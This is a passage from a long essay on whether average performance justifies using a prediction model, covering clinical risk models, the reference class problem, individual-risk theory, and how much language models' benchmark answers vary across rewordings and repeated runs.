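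A medical example from Vickers and colleagues shows the harm of waiting for statistical significance. In a hypothetical test on 600 men, a model for high-grade prostate cancer has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, but its p-value is 0.058, so a strict reader would call the model unproven. Reaching significance would take a study four or five times as large at that threshold and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 men would probably not be enough. Meanwhile, doctors would keep giving everyone a biopsy, which is the worse option on the evidence they have. Vickers and colleagues still want good statistical evidence that a model predicts the outcome at all.

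Riley and colleagues quote this argument with approval but point out that finding the mean can require knowing the spread. In their example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. A regression formula puts it at 5.1%, but the mean across bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he should decline. The two figures can differ because the formula is curved, so the risk at the average coefficients need not equal the average of the risks. The correction changes the decision but makes little difference to the expected outcome, since by the formula above, a biopsy at a true mean risk of 4.7% has a net benefit of about −0.003. Riley and colleagues note that such reversals are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold.

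A more serious objection is that losses may not be linear. Net benefit adds up patients one at a time, which is reasonable if errors about different patients are independent. But if the uncertainty comes from the model, the same error may affect every similar patient. In the example, there would then be a 60% chance that all 1,000 patients have a risk of 0.05, and treating them would do net harm equal to losing 56 necessary treatments. There would be a 40% chance that they all have a risk of 0.425, and treating them would have a net benefit of 361. The mean net benefit is still 111, but a regulator might reasonably care more about avoiding harm than about gaining an equal benefit. Harm would have to count more than 4.3 times as much as benefit for treating nobody to be the better choice. Treating everyone is therefore still better here even with a fair amount of caution, though it would not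 be if the mean risk were closer to the threshold.

### Benefit to a population as a reason to use a model

The ovarian tumor model ADNEX shows how a model can be worth using even without reliable risk estimates for individuals. At the 10% threshold, it spared 296 women with benign tumors an advanced operation and missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses are as bad as 180 unnecessary operations. Compared with operating on all 894 women, the net benefit is therefore equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women. Another model might achieve the same net benefit by sparing partly different women and missing different cancers. A hospital that wants the best results for its patients as a whole has no reason to prefer one model to the other.

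The strongest evidence for individual instability comes from Barreñada and colleagues, whose 59,400 models gave widely different predictions for individual women, but they don't think this instability disqualifies a model. They write that clinical utility in the population "is sufficient to warrant the use of a decision strategy based on a model". They acknowledge that this may seem paradoxical, and that two equally useful models will often recommend different treatment for the same person. They conclude that doctors should take the uncertainty into account when discussing treatment with patients, and that AI should inform these decisions without dictating them.

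The measures that statisticians recommend also describe groups of patients. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists four that every study should report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the estimated risks of patients with and without the event.

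But a benefit measured at one hospital justifies using the model elsewhere only if the average carries over, and often it does not. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 469 models that researchers had tested on at least one independent set of patients. A single model's AUROC typically varied by about 0.05 between settings, so a model that averages 0.7 could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.6, which the paper classes as poor, to 0.8, which is good. Studies at more hospitals would give a better estimate of the average, but the range to expect at the next hospital would stay nearly the same. Most of the models had only one or two outside tests, too few to show this variation reliably.

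*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis of AI for detecting sepsis, found that performance in a new setting could differ even more from the average. Across 34 reports, the pooled AUROC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933, while the prediction interval for a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983. The prediction interval is wide partly because the reports studied different models and defined sepsis differently, so it overstates how much any one model would vary.

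Calibration can vary even more than the AUROC, which directly affects anyone who uses a threshold. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, also from 2026, used records from several registries to test a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.28 in one registry to 6.18 in another. A doctor who relied on the score in the second registry would have greatly underestimated most patients' risk of death.

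A defender of averages can accept all of this, because the remedy is to measure another average. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where doctors will use it, and updating it if necessary. Their results show that a published AUROC is not a fixed property of the model.

### When every plausible risk leads to the same decision

Better information had value in the worked example only because one of the two risks was below the threshold. If both had been above it, the doctor would have treated the patient either way, and perfect information would have had no value. A wide range of risks can therefore leave the decision unchanged.

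In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, for example, Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026) used records of 6,021 English children born in the early 1990s to predict, from information available around birth, which children would have poor mental health at age seven. They wanted to find families who might benefit from extra support, and their main threshold was a risk of 8%. For a child with an estimated risk of 20%, the middle 95% of bootstrap models gave risks from 10% to 30%. That is a threefold difference, but the whole range is above 8%, so the family would have qualified for support under nearly all of the models.

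But this child is not typical of those the model flagged. Only 142 of the 750 children at or above the 8% threshold had an estimated risk of 15% or more. The rest were closer to the threshold, where Butler and colleagues found that classifications were least stable. The bootstrap also leaves out model and applicability uncertainty.

A stable decision is also not necessarily a good one. The model's c-statistic was 0.66, and only 94 of the 750 flagged children, one in eight, turned out to have poor mental health. The model still has a positive net benefit. At a threshold of 8%, each false alarm offsets $0.08/0.92$, or about 0.087, of a correct flag, so the 656 false alarms cancel out 57 of the 94 correct flags. The result is equivalent to finding 37 of the 304 children who later had difficulties, with no false alarms. This gain is modest and was measured on the same children whose records were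 used to build the model, but it is a better guide to whether the model is worth using than the stability of its risk estimates.

Whether a range is harmless also depends on the threshold. Butler and colleagues suggest that future research consider a threshold of 12%, which falls inside the range of 10% to 30%. If the bootstrap estimates follow a bell curve, about 6% of the models would leave this child unflagged at that threshold. Thresholds can differ between patients too. Riley and colleagues describe two men with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk doesn't justify a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because his risk could be that high.

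### Comparing AI models

The case for judging language models by their averages is that benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing models. Miller argues that a score of 65% on a mathematics test makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. To tell which of two models is better, a researcher needs to know how much of the difference between their means could be due to chance. Variation across questions matters for this comparison only as a source of error.

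The usual standard error assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

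Comparing the models question by question reduces the error. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores on a random question, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

Models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the covariance between their scores positive. In Miller's example, the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, so pairing removes half of the variance. A test then needs about 727 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Miller gives 969, based on a reduction of one third. But the example leaves out the randomness in a model's answers. If each model answers each question once, and its answers vary as much as in Miller's other examples, the test needs about 3,600 questions.

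Wang measured these sources of error using more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of graded answers. *Prediction noise* comes from within-case variation, and *data noise* comes from which questions the benchmark's builders happened to choose. In a paired comparison, much of the data noise cancels. Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. Replacing easy questions with hard ones would lower both scores but leave the expected difference at zero.

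Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in a paired comparison. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, it was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Researchers can reduce prediction noise by running each question many times, and so can often detect much smaller differences without writing new questions. The table gives Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them.

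| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The total noise in a paired comparison with one run per question was also predictable, at about the standard error of one model's own score. For two models that each solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points in single runs could easily be luck.

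On one coding test, however, data noise was larger than prediction noise when Wang set the models to answer less randomly. Wang studied only tests that grade answers for correctness, and did not adjust for related questions. A model as consistent as GPT-6 Astra also has less prediction noise to average away. Still, the results support much of the case for averages, because when ranking models, most of the variation is either shared between them or can be removed by repeating the test.

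The model with the highest mean is not always the most useful, and Wang gives hypothetical examples. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while another always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher mean, 50% to 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve everything, while the second will stay at 50%. The first takes the lead at the seventh attempt, when its chance of at least one success is $1-0.9^7$, or 52%. Enough repeated runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant, such as 61% accuracy against 60%, so a buyer needs a separate standard for how large a difference matters. Vickers and colleagues can ignore the size of a difference because they assume that the scale already includes every benefit and drawback, but a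 benchmark score usually leaves some out, such as price and speed.

Another objection is that a buyer may have too few cases for its results to come close to the average. If a small firm has five tasks for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least two of them fail. The bus example answers part of this objection, since the statistician makes only one trip and should still take the bus with the better record. If the firm's tasks are random draws from the same pool as the benchmark's and the agent tries each one once, the chances of zero, one or more failures depend only on the average. They would therefore be the same for systems A and B from earlier, which both average 80%.

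The objection is stronger when the tasks are not chosen at random. A travel agency's five tasks are probably all bookings, and Claude Opus 5, for example, handled bookings much less reliably than retail tasks.

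## The view that an individual has no single true risk

A travel agency that judges an AI agent by its success rate on bookings could count only hotel bookings, or only hotel bookings for large families, and the rate would probably change each time. The same problem arises when a patient's risk is estimated from a group of similar patients. Some statisticians and doctors deny that a patient has a single correct risk, although people on both sides of the argument about averages tend to write as if each patient had one and models estimated it with more or less error.

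### One patient, five correct risks

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 people aged 50 for ten years and count how many develop heart disease. One of them, Anna, smokes, has normal blood pressure and has a family history of the disease.

| Group that includes Anna | People | Developed heart disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 50 | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Women | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| Women who smoke | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
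| Women who smoke and have normal blood pressure | 600 | 48 | 8% |
| The same, with a family history | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Suppose also that these counts match the long-run rates exactly, so every percentage is correct. A model that uses only sex and a model that uses all four characteristics can both be perfectly calibrated, yet they give Anna risks of 5% and 15%. If doctors prescribe a statin at a risk of 10%, she qualifies as a woman who smokes, stops qualifying when her doctor considers her blood pressure, and qualifies again when he asks about her family. He could keep adding characteristics, such as her diet and the health of her kidneys, until Anna is the only member of her group and its rate is either 0% or 100%.

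This is the reference class problem, which Stern (2012), in *Individual Risk*, traces to the logician John Venn in 1866. Life insurers had found that 0.011 of the 40-year-old men they insured died within a year. The mathematician Richard von Mises, whom Stern also cites, called it "utter nonsense" to say that any one of these men had a 0.011 probability of dying. Each man belongs just as much to the group of 40-year-old men and women, which has a lower death rate. In Stern's view, even a model with every known and unknown risk factor would not produce true risks. He makes an exception for simple physical processes such as coin flips and, in medicine, the inheritance of single genes.

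Barreñada and colleagues also write that truly individual risks do not exist, for the same reason. But the reference class problem explains only some of the disagreement in the clinical studies. It applies to the QRISK2-style models, most of which used different predictors, but the ovarian tumor models all started from the same six. Among women in Leuven with given values of those six, there is one frequency of cancer, and models that give different estimates of it can't all be right. The reference class differs only where a model dropped a predictor, used a different measurement of one or was trained on another hospital's patients, and the rest of the disagreement is ordinary error.

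### What "individual risk" could mean

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid examines the main interpretations of probability to see whether any of them gives "individual risk" a clear meaning. He starts with the view that probabilities are frequencies in groups. On that view, a group's frequency applies to one member only if the members are alike in every relevant respect, which is a strong assumption to make about patients.

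Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as a person's betting odds, needed a weaker condition. Someone considers a series of people *exchangeable* if the order in which she sees them makes no difference to her odds. De Finetti proved in 1937 that if she feels this way about an indefinitely long series, her probability for any particular record of $s$ events among $N$ people must have the form

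$$\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{N-s}\,dF(p),$$

where $F$ describes her beliefs about the long-run frequency $p$. If she learned $p$, she would use it as the probability for each person. But this depends on what she knows. In Dawid's example, an examiner who can't tell the students apart can use the overall failure rate as the probability that Karl will fail. Once she hears that Karl is particularly bright, she can't.

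Perhaps the frequencies would settle at some value as she learned more about Karl. Dawid calls this value the "deep" risk, but sees no clear reason to expect that it exists and little evidence that it does. Evidence would be hard to get because she would eventually run out of people who match him. Even a coin toss might become predictable to someone who knew enough about the molecules in the coin and the thumb.

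Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with probabilities for individual events and testing them against what happens. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. Her forecasts match the overall frequency, but they are badly wrong for the odd-numbered days. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to match the frequency on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must become practically identical in the long run.

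This result is about as close as anyone has come to a unique correct answer, but it has serious limits. A forecaster with more information will have different correct probabilities, and no method can guarantee that its forecasts will pass the test. The result also concerns only the long run. A forecaster could change her forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the test does not determine the probability for any particular day or patient.

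Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist but that people can still make useful forecasts about individuals. For a prisoner up for parole, Dawid would use everything he knew about the man to decide the odds at which he would bet on a violent act. Others could judge those odds by Dawid's record on earlier cases. A forecast that uses more detail can be sharper but is harder to check.

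### What doctors concluded

Stern's main clinical evidence is a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared three methods for predicting which intensive care patients would die in the hospital. The methods had similar calibration and discrimination. But when the researchers plotted the risks from two of them, APACHE II and MPM II, against each other, the points scattered widely. They concluded that doctors should not use these estimates for decisions such as withdrawing life support. A hospital short of ventilators would find about the same number of high-risk patients with either method, but some of the patients would be different. Stern argues that neither group has a unique claim to treatment.

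Statisticians have another reason, independent of the reference class, to distrust predictions for one person. In *Individual survival time prediction using statistical models*, Henderson and Keiding (2005) argued that survival is too uncertain for even the best model to give one patient a useful single number. They were responding to researchers who wanted statistical indices to replace doctors' inaccurate guesses about how long terminally ill patients would live. Suppose a patient's risk of death stays constant over time and her median survival is six months. Even if her doctor knows this exactly, there is a 10% chance that she will die within the first two weeks or live more than about 26 months. A range could still help her plan, so the argument is more against single numbers than against models.

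Stern concludes, more practically, that doctors should not base a decision solely on a calculated risk. He suggests basing treatment for hypertension mainly on the patient's blood pressure instead. But people with the same blood pressure are also a reference class, and a broad one. Some classes can be more useful than others even if a patient has no single true risk.

In Anna's table, treating all 1,000 women who smoke has a net benefit of $120 - 880/9$, or about 22 necessary treatments, at the 10% threshold. Treating only the 400 with high blood pressure, 72 of whom develop the disease, raises this to about 36. Adding the 100 who have normal blood pressure and a family history raises it to 41. The doctor gets better results by using more information, and the calculation doesn't require any woman to have a true risk. The choice is harder when one model uses blood pressure and another uses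 family history, since neither group contains the other, but the doctor can still look for data that include both.

### Margins of error for one offender

Courts face a similar question when they use a statistical tool to judge whether an offender will be violent again. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, asked how precisely such tools estimate an individual's risk, given that they inform "life-and-death decisions about individuals". Earlier that year, they had argued that wide margins of error make individual results virtually meaningless.

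Their main example was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. For the largest category they gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group and 0.03 to 0.91 for an individual. Both come from Wilson's formula for a proportion $p$ observed in $n$ people,

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

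With a reoffending rate of 35% and about 120 people, this formula gives the group's interval. For the individual, Hart and colleagues set $n$ to 1. The interval is then 0.03 to 0.91 whether the original study followed a hundred offenders or a million, so it can't measure how well the study estimated anything.

The mistake is easier to see in Hart and colleagues' own example, in which a player wins unless the dealer draws a diamond, so the chance of winning is exactly 75%. They gave a 95% interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal, even though nobody is uncertain about the 75%. Dawid points out that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and no interval describes that usefully.

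Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, attribute the argument to a confusion between confidence intervals and prediction intervals. A confidence interval bounds a fixed property of a population, such as the reoffending rate in a category, while a prediction interval bounds a future observation, such as whether a particular man reoffends. Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use these tools, and want only to remove a bad statistical argument from the debate.

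Hart and colleagues were right that a precise figure for a group doesn't show that its members are alike. Imrey and Dawid define a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. A category at 35% might contain only people at 35%, or equal numbers at 10% and 60%. With one outcome per person and no other information, we can't tell which, just as we can't tell systems A and B apart from one run per case. Hart and colleagues also assumed that each offender has a risk of his own that is hard to measure. Stern denies this, so Stern and Hart's group distrust individual estimates for conflicting reasons.

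### Why no method can guarantee accuracy for everyone

Fixing the list of predictors settles the reference class, but reliable guarantees about each person may still be impossible. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a range for each patient's length of stay that has a 90% chance of being right. *Conformal prediction* is a way to do this with any model. The hospital checks the model's errors on patients whose data it did not use to build the model, then makes the ranges wide enough that they would have contained the actual stays of slightly more than 90% of those patients. If the next patient is exchangeable with them, her range has at least a 90% chance of containing her actual stay.

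That guarantee is an average over patients. If $X$ stands for a patient's characteristics, $Y$ for her outcome and $C(X)$ for her range, the hospital has the first of these properties but would like the second:

$$P\{Y\in C(X)\}\ge 0.9, \qquad P\{Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\}\ge 0.9 \text{ for every } x.$$

If ranges are right 95% of the time for nine tenths of patients and 45% of the time for the rest, they are right 90% of the time on average, but not 90% of the time for each patient.

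The second guarantee is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits this basic result to Vovk and colleagues in 2005. It applies when characteristics vary continuously, as blood pressure does. A method that provides this guarantee for every possible distribution must then give ranges too wide to be of any use. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees and found that even some of these are difficult to achieve. Other researchers have proved similar results for the conditional mean, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the risk itself.

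This is because, if a measurement is continuous and exact, no earlier patient had exactly the same value. The data show only what happened to patients with nearby values, which is evidence about this patient only if we assume that patients with similar values have similar outcomes. Clinical models make such assumptions, for example that risk changes smoothly with blood pressure, and their individual intervals are only as good as those assumptions. The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees for a few large groups, such as men and women. It also doesn't support Stern's claim that individual risks don't exist, because it assumes that outcomes have some distribution at each value of $x$.

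### How far two models can go on disagreeing

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two people who agree on the data cannot keep using models that often disagree substantially, because they can use the disagreement to test the models.

Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 30% and another gives the same patients 10%. Whatever share of them fall ill, at least one model is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. In general, if the two models' average risks differ by $\varepsilon$ in a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of all patients, at least one of them is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Call its error $\Delta$. Shifting that model's risks for the whole group by $\Delta$ lowers its Brier score by

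$$\mu\Delta^2\ge\frac{\mu\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

If two models differ by 20 points on a tenth of patients, the correction lowers the Brier score by at least 0.001. The score can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections is possible. Roth and colleagues show that repeating these corrections produces two models that are both better than the originals and agree almost everywhere.

This is a problem for Stern's claim that conflicting estimates from two accurate models are equally valid. In the intensive care study, one could take the patients to whom APACHE II gave a much higher risk than MPM II and count how many died. At least one method would be wrong about that group, even if both were well calibrated overall. If the death rate fell between the two methods' estimates, correcting both would improve both.

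The test needs enough patients in the region of disagreement. With only 20 patients, an estimate of a true 20% rate has a standard error of about 9 points, too large to choose between 10% and 30%. The two people also have to agree on which population they are predicting for, so the procedure can't settle whether a patient should count as typical of Leuven or of Rome. Agreement also doesn't mean that they have found the patient's true risk, because two models that give everyone the average risk agree perfectly. Roth and colleagues consider individual probabilities unknowable, but they show that people can contest them with evidence.

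### Asking a model the same question again

The case for denying individual probabilities is much weaker for language models than for people, because an evaluator can send a model the same prompt a thousand times, but nobody can rerun Anna's next ten years.

Dawid gives the example of a student, Karl, whose probability of failing statistics might be his failure rate in other subjects, other students' failure rate in statistics, or his own failure rate over unlimited attempts at the statistics exam. These rates will usually differ. If Karl's repeated attempts are exchangeable, no information about other students or other exams would change the third rate. Dawid still hesitates to call it Karl's true risk, because failing once might hurt his confidence and make him more likely to fail again. His long-run rate would then depend partly on luck in his first few attempts. If a language model starts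 each run fresh, with nothing changed, its earlier runs can't affect later ones in this way.

The success probability of a language model also has an exact definition. The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The chance of a complete answer $y$ is the product of these probabilities, so the chance of success on prompt $x_i$ is

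$$p_i=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\ \prod_t P(y_t\mid x_i, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This number exists even if nobody ever runs the prompt, and repeated runs estimate it. It is much more like Stern's exceptions, the coin flip and the inherited gene, than like a patient's risk of heart disease. But it depends on leaving the random draws open. If an evaluator also fixed the seed that determines them, and the computation was otherwise identical, the model would give the same answer each time and $p_i$ would be 0 or 1, like the coin toss with known molecules. Users don't usually know the seed, so they need the probability that leaves it open.

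The reference class problem returns for any question broader than an exact prompt. Suppose a model answers a tax question correctly 95% of the time in one wording and 45% of the time in another that means the same thing. The average success rate is 85% if 80% of users choose the first wording, but 55% if only 20% do. Each figure is correct for its own group of users, but neither is the chance that the model can answer "the question". A new version of the model could change both rates, and runs of the old version might be a poor guide to the new rates.

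Evaluators still have an advantage over doctors, because they can write a missing wording and run it as often as they like, while a doctor can't produce more people exactly like Anna. Repeated runs won't show how often real users choose each wording, so someone has to measure or assume that. But a user who knows which wording she will type can ignore both averages and use the success rate for that wording.

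## How much answers to the same question vary

The tax question with success rates of 95% and 45% is made up, but researchers have measured how often real models change their answers when someone rewords or repeats a question. Their main figures range from a fraction of a percentage point to almost half of all questions, partly because the studies measure different things.

### The same question in different words

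Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, about eight times on average for GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues kept a rewording only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged that it meant the same thing, and another model found that each version implied the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this screening 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models always generated the most likely next token, to keep random sampling from affecting the results.

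Each answer to a mathematics question got one of two labels, correct or incorrect. The two factual benchmarks had a third label, "not attempted", for when a model declined to answer. Faghih and colleagues then compared the labels across all the wordings of a question:

- The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions whose label in the original wording differs from their most common label across wordings.
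- The *flip rate* looks only at questions that the model got right in the original wording, and is the share of these whose most common label is not "correct". A second flip rate covers changes in the other direction.
- *Accuracy on any wording* and *accuracy on all wordings* are the shares of questions that the model got right at least once and every time. They resemble pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of runs.

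Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points when the wording changed, and never by more than 7.3 points. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and for one model nearly 48% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting labels. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models.

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
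| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy over wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that two wordings get different labels | 14% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Correct in at least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Correct in every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% | 70.0% or 87.2% | 84.6% or 88.1% |

In the SimpleQA column, gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancelled out. GPT-4.1 got about 398 of 1,040 questions right in the original wording. For 45 of these (11.3%), the most common label was not "correct". Of the 642 questions it had not got right, 46 (7.2%) had "correct" as their most common label, so accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Another 54 or so questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer, bringing the total number of mismatches to 145.

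Some of the largest figures have little to do with accuracy because of the third label. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, had conflicting labels for 47% of the SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of them right. Nearly all of its conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer. That difference matters to a user who might believe the wrong answer, but it doesn't mean the model switched between answering correctly and failing to.

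The arithmetic figures need more caution because Faghih and colleagues report two different values for accuracy on all wordings of the mathematics questions, as the table shows. The maximum of nearly 48% comes from the smallest model on GSM8K, but a more detailed breakdown of the same model's results implies about 65%.

Some of the rewordings were probably faulty too. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, strong and weak alike, as we would expect if a few rewordings had lost a number or a condition. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge of whether the rewordings kept the original meaning, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by half, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. Bad rewordings may therefore account for a third to a half of the stronger models' small mismatch rate on arithmetic.

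Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to even one wording of a question as evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably retrieve it, since a lucky guess is unlikely with so many possible answers. To improve retrieval, they had seven models reword SimpleQA questions before answering, and six got more questions right. Part of the gain seems to come from guessing more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

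### Rewording multiple-choice tests

A year earlier, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had tested rewording on a much larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice tests, each in its original wording and five others. Depending on the test, the models chose at least two different options for 15% to 30% of the questions on average, and three or more for less than 6%.

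Most models scored lower on the rewordings. The models may have seen the original questions in training, although Faghih and colleagues point out that memorization can't explain the many questions that models get right only after rewording. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On every test, the rank correlation between original and typical reworded scores was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the argument that averages are good enough for comparing models, even when many individual answers depend on the wording.

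A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. The six weakest models all averaged about 24%, close to random guessing, and had almost identical scores on each test, as if they always picked the same option. Such models never change their answers, so the average of 15% to 30% probably understates how often the other models change theirs. More accurate models were less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among larger ones.

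### Running the same prompt again

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, kept the prompt fixed and measured how much results changed from run to run. They tested 12 models, and also 10 reasoning strategies, which are procedures for using a model, such as sampling several solutions and taking a vote. They ran each combination 30 times on six tasks. On one of these, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored its runner-up in 88%. If a researcher had run each of the two strategies once, the better one would therefore not have scored higher 23% of the time.

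Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance in scores on individual problems by source. About three quarters came from identifiable sources, mainly differences between tasks, problems and systems. Whole runs that went better or worse than usual accounted for only about 1%. The remaining quarter was unexplained. The calculation already accounts for how well each system usually does on each problem, so most of this remainder should be within-case variation, though they leave a breakdown by problem to future work.

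Some scoring systems magnify such changes. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, rated models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that ranks its members with a version of chess's Elo system. They ran five models three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, because it solved different problems each time, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. In one very hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points.

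### Steady scores, unsteady answers

Other researchers have found very little variation between runs. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organizing software teams. They ran each model five times with each of three prompt styles. The standard deviation of the total score was between 0.10 and 0.58 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

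But a steady total does not show that the individual answers are steady. If the results on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score on $N$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{N}}.$$

The numerator is the within-case variance. The highest standard deviation, 0.58 points, was for GPT-5 mini with a prompt that asked it to rely on the official Scrum guide. Its within-case variance was therefore $993 \times 0.0058^2$, or about 0.034. Two runs on one question give different results with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, twice that question's variance, so two runs of the whole test would differ on about 6.8% of the questions, or 67 of the 993. GPT-5 mini scored 92.4% with this prompt, so its total variance was about 0.070, and roughly half of that was within cases.

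At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.10 points with the simplest prompt, which implies that two runs would differ on only about two questions. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and comparing the highest and lowest of nine standard deviations exaggerates the contrast. Still, dozens of answers could change between runs even when the spread in scores is about half a point.

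The apparent conflict with ReasonBENCH is partly due to the number of questions, since its tasks had only 50 to 109 problems. If individual answers on a 100-question test were as unreliable as those on the Scrum test, with a within-case variance of 0.034, the standard deviation of the score would be 1.8 points, three times as large as on the Scrum test.

Some of the Scrum answers did stay the same, including wrong ones. With every style of prompt, all three models accepted the statement that the Product Backlog "might" commit to a Product Goal. The answer key marks it false because Scrum makes this commitment mandatory.

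### Why answers change at temperature zero

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, which should make answers as repeatable as a fixed seed does, but in practice they still change. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and found about as much spread in the scores at 0 as at 0.7. Some of that spread may not come from the model, because strategies can include random choices of their own.

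One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives this example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1.$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small to register next to $10^{20}$ and disappears.

Answers to the same question vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A common explanation was that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is usually not the cause, because the standard computations in a language model rarely depend on which calculation finishes first.

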